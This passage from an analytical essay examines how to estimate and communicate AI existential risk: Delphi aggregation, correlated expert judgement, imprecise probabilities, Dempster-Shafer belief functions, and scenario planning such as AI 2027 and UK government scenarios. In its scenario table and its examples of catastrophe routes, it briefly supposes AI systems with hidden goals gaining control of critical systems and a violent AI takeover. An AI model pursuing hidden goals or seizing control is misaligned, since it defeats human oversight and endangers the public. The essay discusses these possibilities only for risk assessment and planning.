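3. **Estimate.** Each person privately makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

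For quantities, participants usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is in that range. The ecologist Victoria Hemming and colleagues have shown how to add Cooke's performance weights to the last step, when the estimates are combined. Participants don't have to reach agreement, so the spread of their final estimates shows how much they still disagree.

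Evidence from other fields is encouraging for Delphi. In a 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with the combined answers of people who had not interacted. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were also usually better than ordinary discussion groups, but not consistently better than other structured methods. These counts don't show how large the improvement was, and most of the questions had answers that researchers could check soon afterwards.

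For AI risk, the most reliable benefit of discussion may be clarifying what people mean. Suppose the forecaster who said 50% was including permanent disempowerment, while the other four meant only extinction, and her estimate for extinction is 15%. Once the group notices and uses her 15%, the mean falls from 13.1% to 6.1%, although nobody has changed their mind. Discussion did much less to resolve real disagreements in the 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration that followed it.

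### Experts who share their sources

People who discuss a question hear the same arguments and may start to make the same mistakes. Experts on AI risk have often read the same few books and reports even before they meet, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. This limits what human experts can add, just as it limits what Kauk's 241 language models can add. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand experts provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent ones.

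A large survey can therefore give false confidence. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a mean of 16.2%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. This standard error measures how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion of researchers like those who replied. If their errors about the risk itself had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the average would have a typical error of about 11.5 points.

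The survey data can't reveal this larger error, because a mistake everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. Where experts have answered test questions, analysts can check whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Nobody can do this for existential catastrophes, so any estimate of how correlated experts' errors are on AI risk is a guess.

An analyst can still look for obvious overlap and count people who share the same sources as one forecaster. If the forecasters who said 3%, 12% and 50% all learned about AI risk from the same teacher, averaging those three first and then averaging the result with the other two forecasts gives 7.4% instead of 13.1%. If instead the two sceptics share a source, the same method gives 16.3%. Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of groupthink, so the analyst would need evidence about who influenced whom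 to justify either adjustment.

### Publishing the answers and choosing a summary

Every rule for combining answers discards information, so organisers should publish the individual answers and the reasons for them. Five people who all said 13.1% would have the same mean as the five forecasters here, but a minister should react differently to the two groups. When the answers range from 0.1% to 50%, the minister can ask what the people at each end disagree about and whether research could settle it.

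Averaging can even hide the disagreement completely. Cooke and colleagues describe one expert who gives a range from 0 to 1 and another who gives a range from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which looks as precise as either expert's answer but contains no value that either thought likely. Combining the full distributions would keep both groups of values visible.

The minister could fairly object that a list of answers isn't enough to make a decision. Suppose a law requires outside inspections of AI laboratories whenever the estimated risk is above 5%. Inspections would be required if the estimate were the mean of the five forecasters' answers, but not if it were the median. Publishing all five answers lets people see that the decision depends on the rule for combining the estimates, but somebody still has to choose that rule.

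In Cooke's approach, everyone involved commits to a method for combining judgements before they see the answers. Hanea and Nane call the result "rational consensus", because people can accept the method even if they disagree with the number it produces. Agreeing on the method in advance stops a government from deciding whether it wants inspections and then choosing the average that supports its decision, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

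## Whether uncertainty should be expressed as one probability

A minister who has five forecasts between 0.1% and 50% could combine them into one number or keep the whole range. A single forecaster with little evidence could likewise report 3%, or say that anything from 0.1% to 50% seems reasonable to her. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for decades about whether a range is more honest than a single number or only less useful.

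### The case for a single number

One argument for using single probabilities is based on betting. Suppose a forecaster thinks 10p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and 80p is fair for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. She should then be willing to sell both for 90p, but she would lose 10p whatever happened, because exactly one ticket would pay out. If her prices added up to more than £1, she would lose money by buying both tickets. Only prices that add up to exactly £1 avoid a certain loss, and the other rules of probability have similar justifications.

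The betting argument for a single probability assumes that a forecaster would buy or sell a given ticket at the same price. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if there is a catastrophe and another pays £1 if there isn't. She would pay up to 5p for the first but sell it only for 20p or more, and would pay up to 80p for the second but sell it only for 95p or more. Buying both costs her at most 85p and selling both brings in at least £1.15, so nobody can trap her into a certain loss. The argument therefore shows that single numbers should obey the rules of probability, but not that everyone needs a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that the philosopher Jon Williamson rejects probability ranges partly because they don't fit the one-price account of belief.

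Another argument for using one probability is that governments can't avoid acting as if the risk had one. Suppose a minister values avoiding a catastrophe at £1 trillion, and a licensing law that costs £1 billion would halve the risk. If she weighs costs and benefits by their probability, the law is worth passing when the risk is above 0.2%. Now suppose she rejects the law but spends £20 billion on a measure that cuts the risk by only a tenth, which is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%. No single probability would justify both decisions, and the law would have reduced the risk more for less money.

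But each decision shows only which side of a threshold she is on. If she thinks the risk is somewhere between 1% and 50%, she can pass the licensing law without choosing a number. The argument is stronger when the threshold falls inside her range, because she must then act as if the risk were above it or below it. Defenders of ranges reply that she may be undecided, which differs from thinking the options equally good. If she thought them equally good, making the law slightly cheaper would lead her to support it, but it might not if she is undecided.

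Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree. A product manager at Metaculus argued this in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, noting that people understand phrases such as "very unlikely" in very different ways. But people can also interpret the same number differently. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts.

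The Metaculus reply imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move only from 10% to 10.2%. They therefore disagree about the attack as well as about the final outcome.

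The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an attack, and the risk after an attack is one in a thousand, then attacks alone contribute one in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is ten times her estimate of one in a million. The reply describes her change of mind as tenfold, so "one in a thousand" is probably a mistake for one in 100,000, which would be consistent. The mistake supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if she had called the risk "negligible" and said it would become "more serious" after an attack.

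### Which premises the reply rejects

The Metaculus reply agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI risk has no clear reference class, and it doesn't claim to have a trusted model. But it disputes their premise that forecasters have no relevant track record, arguing that people who are consistently right about the pace of AI probably understand what drives it. It also disputes that a government must be able to justify a probability before using it. In its view, a well-supported estimate of a tiny risk, such as an asteroid impact, may help less in setting priorities than a set of speculative cases about a much larger risk.

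The claim about track records looks weak after the 2022 tournament, where short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk. The objection about justification is better. Someone has to divide a research budget between asteroids, pandemics and AI, and waiting for a figure that satisfies every sceptic would also be a decision. This argument is less convincing for a ban on open models, because the people it would disadvantage can reasonably ask why another person's guess should bind them. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly concerned with such policies.

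The reply's best evidence comes from a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The question opened on 11 December 2021, and the forecasters' combined estimate was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers and magazines printed confident articles saying Russia wouldn't invade. Readers could learn something useful from the changing number. But that forecast could be checked against events within three months, while a similar rise in forecasts of AI catastrophe would only show that forecasters had become more worried.

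### Ellsberg's urn

The case against using a single probability often starts with a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble at random, and you choose between bets that pay the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
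| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single set of probabilities can justify both preferences. Preferring I to II makes sense only if red is more likely than blue. Bets III and IV both win on yellow, so preferring IV to III makes sense only if blue is more likely than red.

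These people seem to be avoiding bets with unknown chances. Someone who compared the bets by their worst cases would make the same choices, since 1/3 is better than 0 and 2/3 is better than 1/3. If that is a reasonable way to choose, then a reasonable person doesn't always act on one probability.

Defenders of single probabilities can say that many people choose badly, or that they suspect a trick, since a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may know what is in it. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than its fame suggests. And you can remove the ambiguity from bet II by tossing a fair coin to choose between blue and yellow, which makes your chance of winning half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Nobody has an equivalent method for AI, because no known symmetry links the chance of catastrophe to the chance of something else.

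### Fifty per cent from data and from ignorance

One objection to expressing uncertainty as a single probability is that the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen fifty heads, and you know nothing about a second coin except that it may be biased. You would probably put the chance of heads at 50% for both, even though you have never seen the second coin tossed.

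Under Laplace's rule, a head on the next toss would raise your probability for the well-tested coin from 50% to 50.5%, and your probability for the unknown coin from 50% to 67%. A defender of single numbers can therefore say that a forecaster should report both a probability and how easily new evidence would change it. This seems a good answer for AI risk, where knowing that one experiment could move an estimate from 10% to 1% or 50% is a reason to run it. But it doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the well-tested coin. The defender has to call that preference a mistake, at least for a single bet with no chance to learn anything first.

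A harder problem is that ignorance doesn't determine a single probability when people can describe the question in several ways. Suppose a forecaster knows only that superintelligence will take between 10 and 100 more years to build. If she treats every number of years in that range as equally likely, there is an even chance it will take less than 55 years. If she instead treats every average speed as equally likely, from a hundredth of the remaining work each year to a tenth, there is an even chance it will take less than about 18 years. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* uses a general version of this problem to argue that a single probability distribution can't represent having no opinion.

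### Sets of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley have all defended an alternative called imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions. Each function assigns consistent probabilities to all claims. Joyce's version resembles a committee whose members each have precise opinions that fit the evidence. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they differ. Levi argues that a clear-thinking person may have no settled view because they see that the evidence makes any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

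A set holds more information than a range does. Consider a forecaster whose set contains three functions:

| | Risk without a licensing law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 1% | 0.5% |
| Function B | 5% | 2.5% |
| Function C | 20% | 10% |

If she reported only the ranges, 1% to 20% without the law and 0.5% to 10% with it, a reader couldn't tell whether she thinks the law helps, because the ranges overlap. The full set shows that she is sure the law halves the risk and unsure only about how large the risk is.

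When evidence arrives, a forecaster who gives a range updates each probability in it separately. A warning sign that is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe would move her range from 1–20% to about 4–50%. But if she had represented complete ignorance with every probability from 0% to 100%, her range would stay the same however strong the warning, so she could never learn from evidence. Walley replied that complete ignorance is a trivial state, and that someone who starts with slightly less than the full range can still learn. The forecaster may have chosen a range because she couldn't defend an exact 5%, but she then has to defend both endpoints, including why the range starts at 1% and not 0.5%.

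The philosopher Roger White found another strange consequence of using a range of probabilities. Suppose a friend picks a claim you know nothing about, so your probability for it ranges from 0% to 100%. On the heads side of a fair coin she writes either the claim or its denial, whichever is true, and she writes the other on the tails side. She paints over the original markings and tosses the coin. Before you look, your probability for heads is 50%. If you then see the claim facing up, the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads now ranges from 0% to 100% too. Seeing the denial would have the same effect, so you know in advance that looking will replace a clear 50% with complete uncertainty. Defenders of ranges reply that the change is sensible for each probability in the range, since anyone already confident about the claim would learn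 a lot about how the coin landed.

### Refusing a certain gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that there is no good rule for acting on a set of probabilities. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone tells you about two bets, then offers them to you one right after the other.

- Bet A costs you $10 if it rains and pays you $15 if it doesn't.
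- Bet B pays you $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't.

If you take both bets, you gain $5 whether or not it rains. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because A has an average loss only if rain is more than 60% likely, and B only if it is less than 40% likely. Across your probability functions, A's average result ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If a bet is optional whenever some of your functions give it an average gain and others an average loss, you may refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5.

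A government could make the same mistake with policies. One research programme might pay off only if alignment is easy, and another only if it is hard. Officials who are very unsure how hard alignment is could reject each programme as unproven, even though funding both would be certain to do more good than it cost.

Elga considers several ways to avoid refusing both bets. You could bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint of your range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you, and you adopted a range because the evidence doesn't support anything so exact. You could instead let your refusal of A narrow your range to 60–80%, so that you accept B, but that would change your opinion about the weather without any new evidence about it. Or you could adopt a rule against refusing B after refusing A. Elga objects that B has the same possible results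 whether or not anyone offered you A, so if you care only about money, your earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

A commenter on *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post about Elga's paper, suggested treating the two bets as one choice between four options. Accepting both leaves you better off than refusing both whatever the weather, so you can rule out refusing both. This helps before the betting starts, but once you have refused A, only B is left, and your range of probabilities still allows you to refuse it.

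Chandler shows that a more cautious rule avoids the problem. Under this rule, you judge each option by its lowest expected result across your set of probabilities, taking into account what you will do later.

1. If you accept A, then accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing it could leave you with an average loss of $5. You will therefore accept B.
2. If you refuse A, then accepting B could mean an average loss of $7.50, while refusing it leaves you with nothing gained or lost. You will therefore refuse B.
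3. You are choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so you accept A and then B.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has accepted that such a rule prohibits refusing both bets. But Chandler notes that the rule can also lead people to turn down free information. More permissive rules still allow people to refuse both bets, and *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's requirements for sequences of choices are too strong in any case. Given these responses, Elga's bets no longer show that using a range of probabilities is irrational, but they do show that a forecaster who reports a range should also explain how to act on it.

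### Belief and Plausibility

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed evidence theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It starts from the evidence and lets some of the weight stay uncommitted to any particular outcome. Lohn (2026) recommends it for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is the weight of evidence for it, which is 1/6 because you know of one star. Its Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it, which is 4/6 because you know two sides are blank. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three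 sides you haven't seen.

For AI, Lohn divides a forecaster's confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe equals C, and Plausibility equals C + I.

This keeps a lack of evidence for a claim separate from evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder. Your Belief in the person's guilt is 80%, but the other 20% isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right person. Similarly, if an expert's Belief in catastrophe is 15%, the remaining 85% may reflect good reasons to expect safety or a lack of knowledge.

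Lohn shows how much this matters by combining two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The evidence supports catastrophe if either expert's does, so the combined Belief adds up three cases:

- Both support it: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Only the first does: 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12
- Only the second does: 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17

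The combined Belief is 0.32. The remaining 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 is ignorance, so the Plausibility is 1.

If the rest of each answer is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts then partly contradict each other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29

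Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

In a third version, an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% of the weight to ignorance. The first expert then gives a weight of 0.045 to catastrophe, 0.255 to no catastrophe and 0.7 to ignorance. For the second expert, the weights are 0.06 for catastrophe, 0.24 for no catastrophe and again 0.7 for ignorance. Adding up the same three cases as before gives catastrophe a weight of 0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.0762. The shared ignorance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the conflict is 0.045 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.06 = 0.0261. Dempster's rule divides the catastrophe weight and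 the shared ignorance by 1 − 0.0261 = 0.9739, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance.

| What the analyst does with the rest of each answer | Belief and Plausibility (Dempster) | Belief and Plausibility (Yager) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| Treats it as evidence against catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| Treats it as evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

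The same two figures, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a Belief of anything from 3% to 32%. This supports Lohn's advice to also ask experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, because those answers are needed to tell which row of the table applies.

### Testing the brief

The combination rules depend on strong assumptions. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which a Bayesian would get by starting at 50% and treating each expert's answer as independent evidence. From that starting point, an answer of 15% lowers the probability. If both experts had started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 81%. Independence matters just as much when experts assign the remainder to ignorance. Ten experts with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] would have a combined Belief of 80%, even if all ten had based their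 answers on the same book. Lohn recommends a form of logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence.

A more serious problem arises when the brief converts triplets back into probabilities using C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. This rule converts [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to 0.001/0.004, or 25%. A common alternative splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%.

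| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|
| The half-seen die | 33% | 42% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |
| Complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1] | Undefined | 50% |

The brief's rule gives catastrophe a probability of 100% when an expert has weak evidence for it and none against. When ignorance is high, the rule is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the inputs. For example, changing the weights for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] doubles the probability from 25% to 50%. A footnote in the brief says that ignorance works like a starting probability of 0.5, but that describes a rule that splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which the brief's rule does not do.

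This weakens one of Lohn's examples. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group's estimate was about 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics. Under C/(C + N), these give 25% and 0.1%. If ignorance is instead split equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, they give 50% and 25%, which differ only by a factor of two.

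Splitting probability equally among the possible outcomes isn't clearly right. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, complete ignorance becomes a 50% risk. If the analyst divides catastrophe into extinction and permanent disempowerment, the same ignorance becomes a 67% risk. People who want to keep ignorance separate from probability have good reason not to convert one into the other. Smets, in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, blames much of the confusion in this field on the use of one name for several different theories.

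Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give varied and paradoxical results, and calls this an important shortcoming. Suppose one expert gives 99% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, while another gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to disempowerment. Dempster's rule assigns 100% to disempowerment because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate. However, judging how reliable a source is may sometimes be easier than judging whether its claim is true. Lohn grants that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

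The brief also says that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policies. They would be a poor reason to act, because almost any outcome has a high Plausibility when people know very little. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, but the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%.

In a deeper objection, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, he adds that analysts usually know things that Belief can't express, such as which of two events is more likely. A forecaster with no evidence close to proving either extinction or survival might still reasonably think survival more likely.

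Belief handles complete ignorance better than sets of probabilities do. Under Dempster's rule, someone who starts at [0, 0, 1] and then hears an expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] adopts the expert's triplet, whereas someone whose probabilities cover everything from 0% to 100% keeps that full range after hearing the same expert. Smith (2022) counts this among the reasons to prefer evidence theory in *Respecting evidence*. The two approaches are closely related, since every assignment of Belief corresponds to a set of probabilities whose lowest values match it.

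### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Probabilities, sets of probabilities and triplets all start from a list of possibilities, and nobody can list every route to an AI catastrophe.

Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended evidence theory can express the fear of events that nobody can imagine, while probability theory covers only the possibilities people have in mind. Some versions of evidence theory let an analyst give weight to the possibility that none of the listed outcomes will happen. The contrast seems overstated, because a forecaster can also add "something else" to her list and give it a probability.

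Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from an engineered pandemic at 1%, from a violent AI takeover at 2% and from all the routes she hasn't thought of at 3%, and assumes that only one can happen. Her total is 6%. Then a colleague describes a new route, and she gives it 2%. She could subtract this from the 3% for unknown routes, which keeps the total at 6%. Or she could decide that her list was less complete than she had thought, keep the 3% and raise the total to 8%. Both choices are consistent with the rules of probability.

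Evidence is also hard to apply to a catch-all category for unknown routes to catastrophe. To update her estimate after a laboratory accident, a forecaster has to judge how likely the accident would be if an unknown route were the real danger, which she can't do without knowing anything about the route. Carpenter and colleagues raise a related difficulty for insurers, who need to know what could go wrong before they can estimate how large the losses would be.

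*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) starts from a puzzle about limited awareness. People can't control which possibilities they are unaware of, and each discovery surprises them, yet they seem to learn which situations tend to produce surprises. A safety team could list the kinds of AI failure it expects next year and count how many real failures fall outside the list. If 30 out of 100 do, the team has good reason to expect its next list to be incomplete too.

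That record would justify a substantial catch-all probability for ordinary failures, but it wouldn't show how many of the surprises could end in catastrophe, for the same reason that a count of near misses doesn't. A government also can't use a probability for "something else" to judge whether inspections, a treaty or a shutdown switch would help. Someone would first have to identify a specific possibility and separate it from the catch-all.

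## Scenarios in place of forecasts

Planners often describe specific possibilities in scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, and people can use it to prepare without needing to give it a probability. Researchers have defined the word in many ways, but in *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) examined more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more shared terminology than the field's reputation for confusion suggests.

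Planners choose a scenario because it could plausibly happen and would require them to do something they aren't already doing. A forecast gives a probability, such as "There is a 30% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030." A prediction describes the course of events the author thinks most probable, even if it reads like a story. A worst case is whatever the author thinks would do the most harm.

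Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* traces the method to RAND in the 1950s, where the physicist Herman Kahn used it for military strategy. Pierre Wack developed it further at the oil company Shell and called it the "gentle art of reperceiving" because he wanted to change how managers saw their business. In the early 1970s, Wack's team described a future in which oil-exporting countries sharply raised prices. This happened in 1973, and Shell became the usual example of the method's success.

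A good forecast may not be enough to plan with, and the same would be true of an accurate p(doom). Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. The company carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but never thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. If demand grew a hundredfold while the mainframes' share of it fell from 90% to 0.5%, the company's sales would fall by more than 40%, even if its forecast was exactly right.

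### Building a set

Suppose a medium-sized country with no leading AI company has to decide how to spend its budget for AI emergencies over the next five years. Its planners could build a set of scenarios as follows.

1. They write down the decision, because a scenario that couldn't affect it is no use to them.
2. They list the forces that matter, such as computing power, investment, public opinion, rivalry between the US and China, and how those two countries regulate their AI companies.
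3. They put the predictable forces, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory, into every scenario. They drop those that would hardly affect the decision, such as which company is ahead.
4. From the rest they pick the two most important and uncertain. Here these are how fast AI capabilities grow and how strongly American and Chinese institutions respond.
5. They combine the extremes of each, check that every combination makes sense and write a short account of it.
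6. For each future, they ask what the country would need and what people would notice first.

| Future | What the country would need | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, strong response | Trained inspectors who can apply foreign safety standards, and regular reviews to remove rules that cost more than they prevent | Each new model improves less than the last, and US and Chinese officials test models before release |
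| Slow growth, weak response | Its own liability law, incident investigators and defences against AI-assisted fraud and hacking | Each new model improves less than the last, and similar accidents recur without an investigation |
| Fast growth, strong response | Agreements that guarantee access to restricted models, a role in checking treaties and support for people who lose their jobs | AI does most AI research, and the two governments delay models that fail tests |
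| Fast growth, weak response | Ways to run hospitals and power grids without AI, legal power to shut down data centres and allies who would act together | AI does most AI research, and officials rely on what companies choose to tell them |

The planners can now test each proposal against all four futures. A team of incident investigators would be useful in every one. A ten-year programme to train inspectors would suit slow growth, but might finish too late if growth is fast.

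The planners leave the country's own policy off the axes because that is what they are trying to choose. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out British government action for the same reason.

The office had built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

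If planners decide during the consistency check that two outcomes can't occur together, they eliminate a quarter of the 32 combinations, and they may be wrong about the pair. The 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, but the office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or there are legal barriers.

Early signs are also harder to use than they look. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they doubt that such signs should trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically.

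### One detailed story or five outlines

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a single story in which AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", which makes the work closer to a prediction than to a planning scenario, although they also called it one of many possible futures.

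In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she sees an 80% chance that superintelligence will not arrive in 2027.

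The authors' expectations then moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had shifted his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. Later updates appear in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

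| Date | The authors' assessment |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress is running at about 65% of the story's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Measurable progress is running at about 75% of the story's pace |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development |

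The rows describe different milestones, so they don't form a single series. The biggest reason for the November change was a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4%.

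A government that had planned around Kokotajlo's date would have slowed its preparations in late 2025 and sped them up again a year later. One that had prepared for both fast and slow progress would have had less reason to change course. But the authors could tell whether their scenario was ahead of or behind events only because it included dates and quantities.

The Government Office for Science took the opposite approach and described five futures for 2030 without estimating how likely any of them is.

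| Scenario | What AI can do | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | An AI market correction temporarily holds back economic growth |
| Open Frontier | The same | Attackers using widely available models outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | It is hard to confirm that countries follow shared safety standards |
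| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems |

Officials can use these scenarios to test many kinds of policy, but it is hard to see what could prove the set wrong, because the office expects the future to combine elements of several scenarios or move from one to another.

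The five futures also cover a limited range of AI progress. Even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so none of the futures shows progress stopping. In the fastest, Take-Off, AI surpasses experts from 2029 onwards. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, progress will be at least a year ahead of Take-Off.

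The Government Office for Science has already had to replace its scenarios once. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) described five futures, with names such as "AI Disappoints" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". For the 2026 edition, it kept most of the underlying uncertainties but rewrote every scenario.

### Stories that sound likelier than they are

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, even though it cannot make the story more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every future that fits the second description also fits the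 first.

As with Carlsmith's premises, a long story can be unlikely even if each step is likely, but other stories may lead to the same outcome. If ten stories of an AI takeover each had a 3% chance of happening, and no two could both happen, they would have a combined chance of 30%. Readers can therefore go wrong by believing *AI 2027* because it is vivid, or by treating a wrong detail in it as evidence that superintelligence is far away.

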